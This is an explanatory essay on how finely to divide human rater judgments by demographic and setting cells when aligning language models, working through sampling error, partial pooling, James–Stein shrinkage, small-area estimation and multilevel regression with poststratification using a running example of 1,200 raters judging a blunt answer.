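# How Finely to Partition Human Data When Fitting Models to Subgroup Behavior

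## Cells, populations and alignment targets

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text. Developers then adjust them using the judgments of people who read a model's answers and say which is better, or whether an answer is acceptable. People disagree, partly depending on their age, their country or the situation they have in mind. A developer can fit a model to what people in general judge appropriate, or divide the judgments by group and situation and fit the model to each part. Finer divisions preserve real differences that coarser ones average away, but they leave fewer people in each part, which makes the estimates less reliable. Survey statisticians have faced the same choice for decades, because a poll that describes a country well may include only a handful of people from any one town.

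### From judgments to a target

A *rater* is a person who judges model outputs for training or evaluation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare or score several answers to the same request. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments so that it can score answers no rater has seen. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The *alignment target* is the human judgment, or the distribution of judgments, that the model ends up fitted to.

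A developer can follow this procedure without saying whose judgments the model should match. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes the assumption behind RLHF as a fit to the "average" human preference, which treats variation between people as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of AI in organizational decisions, adds that pooled preferences may encode a single consensus set of values. An average is always taken over some population, and if nobody specifies one, it is by default the raters who supplied the judgments.

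Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine language models with American opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* The OpenAI models trained with human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income respondents, while models without it were closer to moderate, lower-income ones. OpenAI reported that its raters were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. The similarity between raters and models only suggests that the raters influenced the models' opinions, since the study did not vary the pool of raters. The models without human feedback also matched the opinions of people over 65 poorly.

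An alignment target can be explicit but coarse, such as a single average for a whole country. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the average appropriateness rating that Americans would give to 555 scenarios. The scenarios combined each of 37 behaviors, such as laughing or cursing, with each of 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 human participants. Three later models from 2025 were each closer than between 96.0 and 98.7 percent of participants.

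The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the models predicted an average while the participants gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues defend it by arguing that a person's rating of appropriateness is an estimate of a shared norm, so distance from the average is error. If they are right, the differences between cells of Americans are mostly noise. But if different kinds of people hold different norms, that distance carries information about them, and the national average is the wrong standard for them. We can't tell which view is right from how accurately a model predicts the average.

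An alignment target can be written as P(y | x, g), the share of group g that gives answer y to question x. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, uses this notation. Let x be "Is this blunt reply appropriate?", let y be "yes", and let g be the adults of one country. Then P(y | x, g) = 0.62 means that 62 percent of those adults approve. If g is instead adults under 35 in the same country, 0.62 may be wrong, although no respondent has changed their mind. A model can therefore be close to the national figure and far from the age-specific one, even when both come from the same poll.

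The group g can combine several attributes. A *cell* is one combination of attributes of people and setting, such as people aged 25 to 34 in one region judging behavior at work. A *partition* divides the data so that every data point falls in exactly one cell.

### What a cell means for three different aims

After specifying the population, developers still have to decide how the model should handle disagreement within it. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims of pluralistic alignment, and cells serve a different purpose in each.

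Under *Overton pluralism*, the model gives every reasonable answer in its response. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The choice of cells helps determine which views are included. A view with 5 percent support in the whole population might have 40 percent in one age band, so its inclusion can depend on whether the developer applies the threshold to the whole population or to each band. Researchers have hardly studied this choice. Wu and Bodhwani found four works that tested Overton pluralism against human evidence, and all four used an undivided population.

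Under *steerable pluralism*, the model should faithfully follow a stated perspective. The cell is part of the instruction, as in "answer in a way that people over 65 in this region would find appropriate." A change in the model's answers is not enough to show success, because a model that reacts strongly to the words "over 65" may only be reproducing a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want to see the answers move closer to what people in the cell said when asked. A cell can be as small as one person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies such personalization as steerable pluralism, whereas Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighboring problem, because predicting one user's tastes does not show that a model represents a population. Their separation is more useful for partitions, because a hundred judgments from one person are a different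 kind of evidence from one judgment each from a hundred people.

The third aim, *distributional pluralism*, is to match response frequencies. If 70 percent of a cell approve of an answer, the model should approve with probability 0.7. Matching only the cell's most common answer is not enough. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, even on contentious questions where members of any political group disagree. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that matches frequencies will repeat a harmful opinion as often as the population holds it. They also ask which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

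### Attributes of people and attributes of settings

Judgments of behavior can depend on attributes of the setting as well as on those of the person judging, such as age, region, religion and schooling. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) imagine a phone with two apps, one for tech support and one for comedy writing, both running on the same language model. A joke that suits the comedy app is out of place in the tech support app. Dividing people by age or region would not capture this difference, because the same person makes both judgments.

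Leibo and colleagues separate situation from culture and from identity and role, but role is hard to classify because it is attached to a person yet depends on who else is present and changes from one situation to the next. For example, a child may have to address an unrelated adult by title, while the adult may speak informally to the child. Anyone who partitions the data has to decide where to put role.

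The distinction matters for data collection because a researcher cannot assign people an age, but can assign them a setting or ask the same person about several. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviors in 10 situations. They gave each participant a random subset of the 150 combinations and indexed every rating by behavior, situation, individual and society. Each combination received thousands of ratings worldwide. Within a single society, even before any division by age or schooling, an average was typically based on 54.3 people, and in the smallest cells on only one.

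### From cells to the whole population

When the cells form a partition and the judgments come from a common sampling scheme, the cells add up to the population figure:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g \, P(y \mid x, g)$$

Here $w_g$ is cell g's share of the population, and the shares sum to 1. The cells must not overlap, and together they must cover everyone. The groups "under 35" and "lives in the north" overlap, so a sum over them would count young northerners twice. If the cells leave out everyone over 65, the sum describes a population without them. For cells that include a setting, the weights must also reflect how often the setting occurs, so a model that people use mostly at work needs more weight on the work cells. Giving every cell the same weight is not neutral. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective in two would then raise its influence without any change in opinion.

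The cells determine the total, but the total does not determine the cells. Wu and Bodhwani show this with an invented example. Two groups of equal size answer a question with two options, and the true shares choosing option A are 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other. A model reverses them:

| | True share | Model's share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
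| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Total variation distance, a common measure of the gap between two distributions, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Here it is 0 for the two groups together and ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6 for each group separately.

Suppose option A is "a blunt answer is appropriate here." The model would then be blunt with the group in which four out of five people object to bluntness, and guarded with the group in which four out of five would accept it. An evaluator who checked only the total would still give the model a perfect score. The example shows that this can happen, not how often it does. Real errors will rarely cancel so exactly, but a good aggregate score never rules out partial cancellation.

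### A running example: 1,200 people and one blunt answer

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant may give a blunt answer when a user asks for its opinion on a draft. The developer asks 1,200 people to judge whether the answer is appropriate, with each person considering only one setting (at work, among friends or in a public forum). The developer counts the blunt answer as appropriate in any setting where at least 60 percent of the people asked about that setting approve.

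The respondents come from four age bands (18 to 24, 25 to 34, 35 to 54, and 55 and over) and five regions. Combined with the three settings, these make 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 cells, each with about 20 people if the developer recruits evenly. The rule requires 720 approvals out of 1,200 for the whole sample and 12 out of 20 for a single cell. If only 11 people in a cell approve, the answer counts as inappropriate there, so one person can decide the result for everyone the cell represents.

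The shares are measured, but the developer chooses the 60 percent threshold. The threshold also discards information because it treats cells at 61 percent and 95 percent the same, while a model meant to match frequencies would have to distinguish them.

Every further attribute multiplies the number of cells by its number of categories, and the number of people stays where it was.

| Attributes crossed | Cells | People per cell, on average |
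|---|---|---|
| Age (4) | 4 | 300 |
| + region (5) | 20 | 60 |
| + setting (3) | 60 | 20 |
| + sex (2) | 120 | 10 |
| + education (6) | 720 | 1.7 |
| + race or ethnicity (5) | 3,600 | 0.3 |

In the last row at least 2,400 cells are empty, however the developer recruits.

### Data that allow such divisions

Work on this problem repeatedly uses three public datasets. Santurkar and colleagues built one of them, OpinionQA, for their comparison. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, ran between 2017 and 2021, each with between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. Pew recruits its panel from a random sample of household addresses and supplies weights to correct for nonresponse. Santurkar and colleagues compute answer distributions for the whole sample and for 60 groups, each defined by one of 12 attributes: region, sex,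 age, education, race, citizenship, marital status, religion, attendance at services, party, income and ideology. There is therefore a distribution for Democrats and one for people over 65, but none for Democrats over 65.

SubPOP extends the same idea to training. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) gathered 3,362 questions, most of them from later Pew surveys and 133 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. Pairing these questions with the answers of 22 groups gave them about 70,000 distributions, which they used to train language models to predict P(y | x, g) directly. In one Pew survey of 2,596 people, Muslims made up 0.7 percent and Hindus 0.9 percent. Taken at face value, those shares come to about 18 and 23 respondents, so splitting on even one attribute can produce a cell as small as those in the running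 example. Every group nevertheless supplies the same number of training examples. Suh and colleagues leave intersections of attributes as an open question.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records judgments of model outputs instead of opinions on public issues. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Every rating links to a profile with the rater's age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, command of English and countries of birth and residence. The data also include an attribute of the setting, because participants chose between open conversations, conversations about their values and conversations about something controversial. The sample leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. At least 600 participants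 belong to samples meant to represent the United Kingdom and the United States. The others are spread over 33 country studies and average fewer than 30 per country. Participants wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged answers to the same request, and a researcher estimating P(y | x, g) must first decide which requests are similar enough to count as one x.

All three datasets record enough about people to define very fine cells, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that this doesn't mean there are enough people to fill them. In OpinionQA's Pew surveys, crossing only region, sex, age, education and race gives 4 × 2 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 960 cells. The largest of the 15 surveys has fewer than 11 people per cell on average, and the smallest has fewer than 3. Crossing all 12 attributes gives about 83 million cells, while the largest survey has 10,221 people.

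## Sampling error, lost differences and partial pooling

A *direct estimate* is the average of only the people in a cell, so it can be badly wrong by chance when the cell has few people. *Complete pooling* avoids most of this chance error by giving every cell the overall average, but that estimate is wrong for any cell that really differs from the rest. A weighted combination of the direct estimate and the overall average has a smaller expected error than either.

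### Two sources of error

Let θ be the share of people in a cell who would approve of the blunt answer if the developer could ask them all. The developer asks n of them, chosen at random, and a share y approves. Over many repeated samples y averages out at θ, and its *sampling variance*, written V, is

$$V = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}$$

Suppose overall approval in the running example is 50 percent. For a 20-person cell with θ near that value, V = 0.5 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.0125, or 125 in squared percentage points. The direct estimate's typical error, meaning the square root of its average squared error, is therefore √0.0125 ≈ 0.112, or 11.2 percentage points.

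In this formula, n is the number of people, not ratings. The formula also assumes a simple random sample, and weighting to correct an unbalanced sample usually increases V.

Complete pooling replaces y with the overall average, μ. With 1,200 respondents, the estimate of μ has a typical error of about 1.4 points, which is small enough to ignore here. The error in each cell is then the difference between μ and the cell's θ. The average square of this difference across cells is the *between-cell variance*, τ². Let τ be 8 points. If the true shares follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the cells lie between 42 and 58 percent. Complete pooling then has a typical error of 8.0 points, however many people the developer recruits.

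So for a 20-person cell, the overall average is a better guess than the cell's own result, even though it ignores every difference between cells. The two are equally accurate when V falls to 64, which takes 2,500 / 64 ≈ 39 people per cell. Sixty cells of that size would need about 2,400 respondents, twice as many as the developer has.

### The weight that minimizes the error

*Partial pooling*, also called shrinkage, gives the cell's own result a weight a and the overall average the remaining weight:

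$$\hat\theta = a\,y + (1-a)\,\mu$$

The error of this estimate is a(y − θ) + (1 − a)(μ − θ). Sampling error averages zero in every cell, whatever its true share, so the cross term disappears when we square the error and average it:

$$E[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2] = a^2 V + (1-a)^2 \tau^2$$

A larger a lets in more sampling error and a smaller one loses more of the real differences. The derivative with respect to a is 2aV − 2(1 − a)τ². Setting it to zero gives the best weight, written ω, and the error that remains:

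$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}, \qquad E[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2] = \frac{\tau^2 V}{\tau^2+V}$$

The remaining expected squared error is smaller than both V and τ². The derivation uses only averages and variances, so it does not assume a normal distribution. In the running example, ω = 64 / (64 + 125) = 0.34, and the expected squared error is 64 × 125 / 189 = 42.3, which corresponds to a typical error of 6.5 points.

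| People per cell | Typical error, direct | Complete pooling | Partial pooling | Weight ω | A 70% result becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.20 | 54% |
| 20 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 0.34 | 57% |
| 40 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 0.51 | 60% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 0.72 | 64% |
| 300 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 0.88 | 68% |

Partial pooling helps most near 40 people per cell, where the direct estimate and complete pooling are about equally good. With 300 people per cell it hardly changes the direct estimate, and with very few it comes close to complete pooling.

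### What happens to a cell with 14 approvals

Suppose 14 of the 20 people in one cell approve. The direct estimate is 70 percent, which meets the developer's 60 percent rule. Partial pooling lowers the estimate to 50 + 0.34 × 20, or about 57 percent, so the blunt answer now counts as inappropriate in that cell.

The reason is that the same result has two possible explanations. The cell's true approval rate may be near 70 percent, or it may be nearer 57 percent and the developer happened to reach more approvers than usual. With τ at 8 points, cells near 70 percent are rare, but a cell at 57 percent produces 14 or more approvals in about one sample in six. After partial pooling, a cell needs 16 approvals instead of 12 to pass the rule.

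The reversal is a reason for developers to be wary of applying a threshold to shrunken estimates. If the true shares follow the bell curve assumed above, about six of the sixty cells exceed 60 percent. Direct estimation would put about 18 cells above 60 percent, because chance spreads the estimates out. Partial pooling would put only about one above it, because it draws the estimates closer together than the true shares are. Each shrunken estimate is the best single guess for its cell, but the sixty estimates together understate how much the cells vary. A better way to estimate how many cells accept bluntness is to add up each cell's probability of exceeding 60 percent. That probability is about 31 percent for the cell with 14 approvals.

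### From Stein's theorem to small places

The argument so far assumes that the cells are draws from one distribution with a known variance. Stein (1956) made neither assumption in the paper that started this line of work, *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*. He considered several unknown means, each measured with normally distributed error of the same size, and judged the estimates by the sum of their squared errors. An estimator is inadmissible if another is never worse, whatever the true means are, and sometimes better. Stein proved that using each measurement as the estimate of its mean is admissible for one or two means and inadmissible for three or more.

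Stein's informal explanation is that measurements scatter more widely than the things they measure. In the running example, the direct estimates have a variance of about τ² + V = 189, of which only 64 reflects real differences. Pulling the estimates toward a common value corrects for the excess. The theorem holds even if the means are unrelated, but the gain is then usually small because unrelated means tend to lie far from any common value.

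In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula. For k cells with a common V and a chosen target μ, the estimate for cell c is

$$\hat\theta_c = \mu + \left(1 - \frac{(k-2)V}{\sum_j (y_j-\mu)^2}\right)(y_c-\mu)$$

If every true value equals the target, the expected total squared error is 2V, compared with kV for the direct estimates. This error rises gradually toward kV as the true values move away from the target.

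Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, connected this formula to the weight ω. If the true values come from a distribution with variance τ², the fraction in the formula is an unbiased estimate of V / (τ² + V), which is 1 − ω. The James–Stein estimator is therefore partial pooling with a weight estimated from the data. By their formula for its average error, not knowing τ² raises the typical error from 6.5 to 6.7 points with sixty cells like those in the running example. With only five cells, the typical error is 8.7 points, slightly worse than complete pooling.

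To persuade practitioners, Efron and Morris took 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times in the 1970 season and predicted their batting averages for the rest of the season. A batting average is the share of attempts that end in a hit, so each player is a cell with 45 yes-or-no answers. The shrunken estimates gave a player's own average an estimated weight of 0.209 and the average of all 18 players the rest. On a transformed scale, their total squared error was 5.01, compared with 17.56 for the players' own averages. They were also closer to the later results for 15 of the 18 players. The statistician John Tukey had said three years earlier that shrinkage would reduce error by no more than ten percent in practice.

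Real cells rarely have equal numbers of people. Efron and Morris's second example used blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities of El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29 percent above the rate predicted from its age structure, but its sample was so small that shrinkage reduced this to 3.5 percent and moved the city from first place to twelfth. The next city was 21 percent above its predicted rate and had much better data, so shrinkage reduced this only to 19 percent. When cells are unequal in size, partial pooling can change which group appears most permissive, as well as by how much.

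In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot adapted the method to estimate income in American places with fewer than 1,000 residents. Their work became a standard model for *small-area estimation*, the family of methods for places or groups with too few respondents for a usable direct estimate. Bell, in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Variances in Small Area Estimation*, sets it out in two parts, which in the notation used here are

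$$y_c = \theta_c + e_c, \qquad \theta_c = x_c'\beta + u_c$$

The first part says that the survey result y equals the true value plus a sampling error e with variance V, which can differ from cell to cell. The second says that the true value equals a regression prediction plus a remainder u with variance τ². The vector x holds facts already on record for each cell, such as tax data for a town, and β holds the coefficients that turn them into a prediction. The estimate is

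$$\hat\theta_c = \omega_c\, y_c + (1-\omega_c)\, x_c'\hat\beta, \qquad \omega_c = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_c}$$

The weight has the same form as before, but each cell's estimate now moves toward the regression's prediction for cells like it. τ² now measures only the differences between cells that the regression does not explain.

### Estimating the between-cell variance

The simplest way to estimate τ², which can't be observed directly, is to subtract the average sampling variance from the variance of the direct estimates across cells. If the sixty direct estimates have a variance of 189 and V is 125, the estimate of τ² is 64. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses this subtraction in a setting close to alignment, where the cells are individual raters who use a scoring scale differently.

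The subtraction gives an imprecise estimate of τ². In the running example, the estimate would vary by about 35 from one survey to the next, around a true value of 64. Raj points out that small errors in τ² barely affect the expected error, because the error curve is flat at its lowest point. Even large errors in τ² do little harm on average. Assuming half the true τ² raises the typical error from 6.5 to 6.8 points, and assuming double raises it to 6.9. But a large error can change the verdict on a single cell. If the developer assumes double the true τ², the estimate for the cell with 14 approvals is 60.1 percent, and the cell passes.

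The subtraction sometimes gives a negative number, which Raj, following the usual practice, replaces with zero. If the true τ is 8 points, this would happen in about 2 percent of surveys with sixty 20-person cells and about 14 percent of surveys with twenty such cells. An estimate of zero makes ω zero for every cell, so partial pooling becomes complete pooling and the direct estimates get no weight.

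More refined methods can fail in the same way. Bell examined the U.S. Census Bureau's model of child poverty in the fifty states and the District of Columbia. Maximum likelihood, which picks the τ² that makes the data most probable, gave an estimate of zero for every year from 1989 to 1992, as did a variant meant to remove its downward bias. Taken literally, a zero means that the regression would predict every state's true poverty rate perfectly. California's direct estimate for 1992 therefore received no weight, even though it rested on 4,927 households. The stated error variances were also hard to believe, because Indiana's was 0.3 with only 670 households, while California's was 1.3.

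Full Bayesian fitting updates a prior distribution for τ² with the data, then averages the cell estimates over all plausible values instead of choosing one. In Bell's data the most probable value was zero, but a long tail of larger values was also compatible with the survey, and the average for 1992 was 1.6. A τ² of 1.6 would give California's direct estimate, which had a sampling variance of 1.9, a weight of about 46 percent. The error variances also became more sensible, at 1.4 for California and 1.7 for Indiana.

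The averaging matters even more for the stated uncertainty than for the estimates. In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, Kim (2026) first tried a method that uses a single estimate of how strongly to pool. The method's intervals contained the true value only 26 percent of the time in one simulated scenario, and Kim switched to a fully Bayesian version before analyzing the survey.

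A Bayesian analyst has to choose a prior, and the choice affects the answer when there are few cells. The Census Bureau's state model treats all values of τ² as equally likely in advance (Bell, 2024, *Some Practical Statistical Problems in Small Area Estimation*). A common alternative treats all values of τ as equally likely, which favors smaller variances and so more pooling.

Analysts also need to be careful with V, because they usually estimate it from the same few people. If all 20 people in a cell approve, putting y = 1 into the formula gives a sampling variance of zero, so ω becomes 1 and the most extreme cell in the survey is not shrunk at all. Bell considers it most harmful to severely underestimate V when V is large relative to τ², because noisy results then get too much weight. For shares, a simple precaution is to compute V from the overall average or the regression prediction,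 as the running example does. The Census Bureau's model applied a similar correction.

### The cost to unusual cells

All of these results concern error averaged or summed over cells. Stein noted in the 1956 paper that a lower total error must come with larger errors for some components, and that for certain purposes concentrating the error in one component "may be intolerable." In the worst case given by Efron and Morris, the James–Stein estimator's expected squared error for one of k cells is about k/4 times that of the direct estimate, or 15 times for sixty cells. This requires one cell to be about 87 points from an otherwise uniform population, which is impossible for a percentage when the average is 50. The estimator can still be much less accurate than the direct estimate for less extreme cells.

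For a cell whose true share lies d points from the overall average, the expected squared error of partial pooling is ω²V + (1 − ω)²d². This exceeds V, the error of the direct estimate, when

$$d^2 > V + 2\tau^2$$

In the running example, the limit is √253, or 15.9 points. Partial pooling therefore does worse than direct estimation for cells with true approval below about 34 percent or above about 66 percent. Under the bell curve, roughly three cells in sixty fall in those ranges.

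If 75 percent of the people in a cell would accept a blunt answer, the direct estimate has a typical error of 9.7 points. The partially pooled estimate averages 58.5 percent, just below the threshold, and has a typical error of 16.9 points. Under the bell curve with τ = 8, only about one cell in 560 would be that far from the average. A small religious community or a profession with its own manners may be such a cell.

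Small minorities are exposed to this error in two ways. First, if the developer recruits in proportion to population, they have few respondents, so V is large and their estimates are pulled strongly toward the average. With 5 people in a cell, ω is 0.11, and if four of them approve, the estimated approval rate moves from 80 percent to about 53 percent. Second, that average is based mostly on other people's answers.

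Defenders of pooling can answer that the developer doesn't know beforehand which cells are unusual. Noisy estimates also harm a minority whose views are ordinary. If its true approval is 50 percent, direct estimation will wrongly pass the blunt answer in a quarter of samples of 20, and partial pooling in fewer than one in a hundred. I find this argument persuasive where nothing distinguishes the cells before the survey. It is much weaker for a group that the developer has reason to expect will differ, because the model then leaves out something the developer knows.

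The disagreement is also about what counts as a good set of estimates. A method can reduce summed squared error by making the estimate for one cell much worse and those for many others slightly better. Stein observed that there may be little or no improvement over the direct estimates if the criterion is the largest error in any component. The theorem therefore offers little support to someone who cares most about the worst-served group.

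### Ways to protect unusual cells, and their price

One remedy is to limit how far pooling can move a cell's estimate. Efron and Morris had proposed limited-translation estimators, which compromise in this way between the shrunken and the direct estimate, in earlier work. For the baseball players, they capped the movement at 0.68 standard deviations of the direct estimate. The cap cut the worst possible expected error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the direct estimate, and kept 80 percent of the expected reduction in error from pooling.

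The cap improved the prediction for Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris included because he was known to be an exceptional hitter. He batted .400 at the start and .346 afterward. Full shrinkage predicted .290, and the capped version predicted .351. But the cap worsened the prediction for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and went on to bat .316. Full shrinkage predicted .244, and the capped version predicted .218. Munson's prediction had the largest error under either method, so the cap made the worst error in this dataset larger. Capping makes predictions more accurate for players whose early results reflect real ability, but less accurate for those whose early results were luck.

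In the running example, a cap of the same relative size would be about 7.6 points. The cell with 14 approvals would then move only to 62.4 percent and pass the rule.

| Method | Approvals needed out of 20 | Chance of passing if true approval is 50% | If true approval is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 12 | 25% | 96% |
| Partial pooling with a cap | 14 | 6% | 79% |
| Partial pooling | 16 | 0.6% | 41% |

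The cap is a compromise between two kinds of mistake, and developers can't determine from the data how much weight to give each. A developer who thinks being blunt with people who object is worse than being guarded with people who wouldn't mind will want a tighter cap than one who thinks the reverse.

A second remedy is to shrink estimates toward a better target. Stein suggested breaking a very large set of means into parts before shrinking. The Fay–Herriot regression similarly uses predictors to set the target for each group. *How Bayesian Analysis Cracked the Red-State, Blue-State Problem* (Gelman, 2014) describes a voting model that moves each American state's estimate toward a prediction based on its average income, previous vote and region. The estimate for a conservative state with few respondents therefore moves toward the model's prediction for similar states.

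Suppose average approval in the running example is 57 percent among friends, 50 percent at work and 43 percent in a public forum. These differences account for about half of τ², and pooling each cell toward the average for its setting reduces the typical error from 6.5 to 5.0 points. It also lowers ω to 0.20, because less unexplained variation remains. A cell with 14 approvals now gets an estimate of 59.6 percent among friends and 48.4 percent in a public forum. Identical data therefore give estimates 11 points apart, which is reasonable only if the setting really predicts approval. A cell that is unusual even for its setting is pulled harder than before. The developer also needs predictors for every cell, and a minority may differ for reasons that no recorded attribute captures.

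A model can also allow for occasional outliers by replacing the bell curve with a distribution with heavier tails. Bell's 2024 talk shows why this can backfire. In 1989 the direct estimate of child poverty in Connecticut was 2.2 percent, while the regression predicted 10.5 percent. Either the state or its sample was unusual. If the model allows for unusual states, it gives more weight to the direct estimate, and with the heaviest tails that Bell tried the result is 7.2 percent. If it allows for unusual samples instead, the result is 9.7 percent. The 1990 census also put the rate at 9.7 percent, so the low direct estimate was mostly due to a bad sample. The survey alone could hardly have shown which model to prefer.

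The developer can also report intervals and leave doubtful cells undecided. For the cell with 14 approvals, the model's 95 percent interval runs from about 44 to 70 percent, so the developer can't tell from the survey whether approval reaches 60 percent. Reporting the interval is more honest than reporting only the 57 percent estimate. But the assistant still has to answer when a user from that cell asks about a draft, so the developer needs a default for undecided cells.

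The intervals also depend on the model's assumptions. They are right on average over cells that resemble draws from the assumed distribution, but they are least reliable for the cells that differ most from the rest. For the cell with a true share of 75 percent, the interval would include 75 only if at least 18 of the 20 people approved, which happens in about 9 percent of samples. Kim's survey results show a milder form of the problem. Intervals from partial pooling contained the true value less often than they should have, and the shortfall grew as the number of respondents rose from 50 to 800. One plausible reason is that more data make intervals narrower without moving a wrongly specified model closer to the truth.

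Asking more people in the doubtful cell addresses the cause. With 100 respondents instead of 20, the estimate for the cell at 75 percent would average about 68 percent, and the cell would usually pass. If the total stays at 1,200, the other cells lose 80 respondents between them, and their estimates depend more heavily on pooling.

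## Multilevel regression and poststratification with many crossed attributes

*Multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP) estimates each cell using responses from people who share some of its attributes, whereas pulling every cell toward one overall average ignores most of what a developer knows about the cell. In the running example, 20 people aged 18 to 24 in one region judged the blunt answer at work. MRP estimates their cell from their responses and those of the 280 other respondents in their age band, the 220 others in their region and the 380 others in their setting. It then averages the cell estimates, weighting each by its cell's share of the population.

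The method comes from election polling. *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997) combined the models of small-area estimation with the population counts that pollsters use for weighting, which made it possible to fit many more cells than classical methods could. *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (Park, Gelman and Bafumi, 2004) applied the approach to American polls from 1988 and 1992 and compared the estimates with state election results. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) reported that the approach worked well with 64 demographic categories in each of 50 states, or 3,200 cells. However, election results can test only the state totals, not the estimates for the 64 categories within each state.

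Andrew Gelman was also unsure how the method would perform if demographic differences could vary from state to state. He and Yair Ghitza developed a model for that case in *Deep Interactions with MRP* (2013).

### The regression model

For a respondent in age band a and region r who judges setting s, the model is

$$\Pr(y=1) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(\beta_0 + \alpha^{A}_{a} + \alpha^{R}_{r} + \alpha^{S}_{s} + \alpha^{AR}_{ar} + \alpha^{AS}_{as} + \alpha^{RS}_{rs} + \alpha^{ARS}_{ars}\big)$$

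The logit of a share p is log(p / (1 − p)), and the inverse logit turns any number back into a share between 0 and 1. The intercept β₀ sets the general level, and a value of 0 corresponds to 50 percent. If β₀ is 0, judging the answer among friends adds 0.28, being 18 to 24 adds 0.30, and living in a certain region subtracts 0.10, the sum is 0.48, which corresponds to 62 percent approval.

The terms with a single letter are *main effects*. A model with only main effects is *additive*, meaning that moving from work to friends changes the logit by the same amount in every age band and region. The remaining terms are *interactions*, which let the effect of one attribute depend on others. For example, young people might accept bluntness among friends far more than older people do, but no more than older people do at work, and the age-by-setting terms can represent that difference.

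Each kind of term forms a batch with its own variance:

$$\alpha^{A}_{a} \sim N(0, \sigma_A^2), \quad \alpha^{AS}_{as} \sim N(0, \sigma_{AS}^2), \quad \text{and so on}$$

The model therefore partially pools each batch of effects separately. If approval hardly differs between regions, the estimated σ_R will be small and all five regional effects will be close to zero, while the age effects remain large.

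Ghitza and Gelman crossed five income levels, four ethnic groups and 51 states (counting the District of Columbia), which makes 5 × 4 × 51 = 1,020 cells. A model with every interaction has the following number of terms.

| | Running example | 5 × 4 × 51 design |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 60 | 1,020 |
| Intercept | 1 | 1 |
| Main effects | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 5 + 4 + 51 = 60 |
| Two-way interactions | 20 + 12 + 15 = 47 | 20 + 255 + 204 = 479 |
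| Three-way interactions | 60 | 1,020 |
| All terms | 120 | 1,560 |
| Variances | 7 | 7 |

Ordinary regression could not estimate 120 terms from 60 cells, because many combinations of terms would fit the data equally well. The normal distributions solve this by favoring combinations with small effects. They also help the model handle empty cells. If nobody aged 55 or over in one region judged the public forum, the model still has estimates for that age band, region and setting.

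In a model with only main effects, the number of coefficients grows much more slowly than the number of cells. *Poststratification*, a guide for users of the statistical programming language Stan, gives an example with four age brackets, two sexes, five income brackets and 50 states. These make 2,000 cells, but the model needs only 61 coefficients. Adding five levels of education raises the number of cells to 10,000 and the number of coefficients to 66.

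### Why a fine partition costs little

Including interactions reduces accuracy only slightly when the data provide little evidence for them, because their estimated variance is then small and the cell estimates stay close to those of the additive model. To quantify the loss in the running example, we can split the between-cell variance of 64 squared percentage points into 32 from setting, 12 from age, 8 from region and 12 from exceptions peculiar to single cells. For simplicity, we assume that the effects add up in percentage points and that the variances are known.

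| People per cell | Typical error, direct estimate | Main effects only | Main effects and interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

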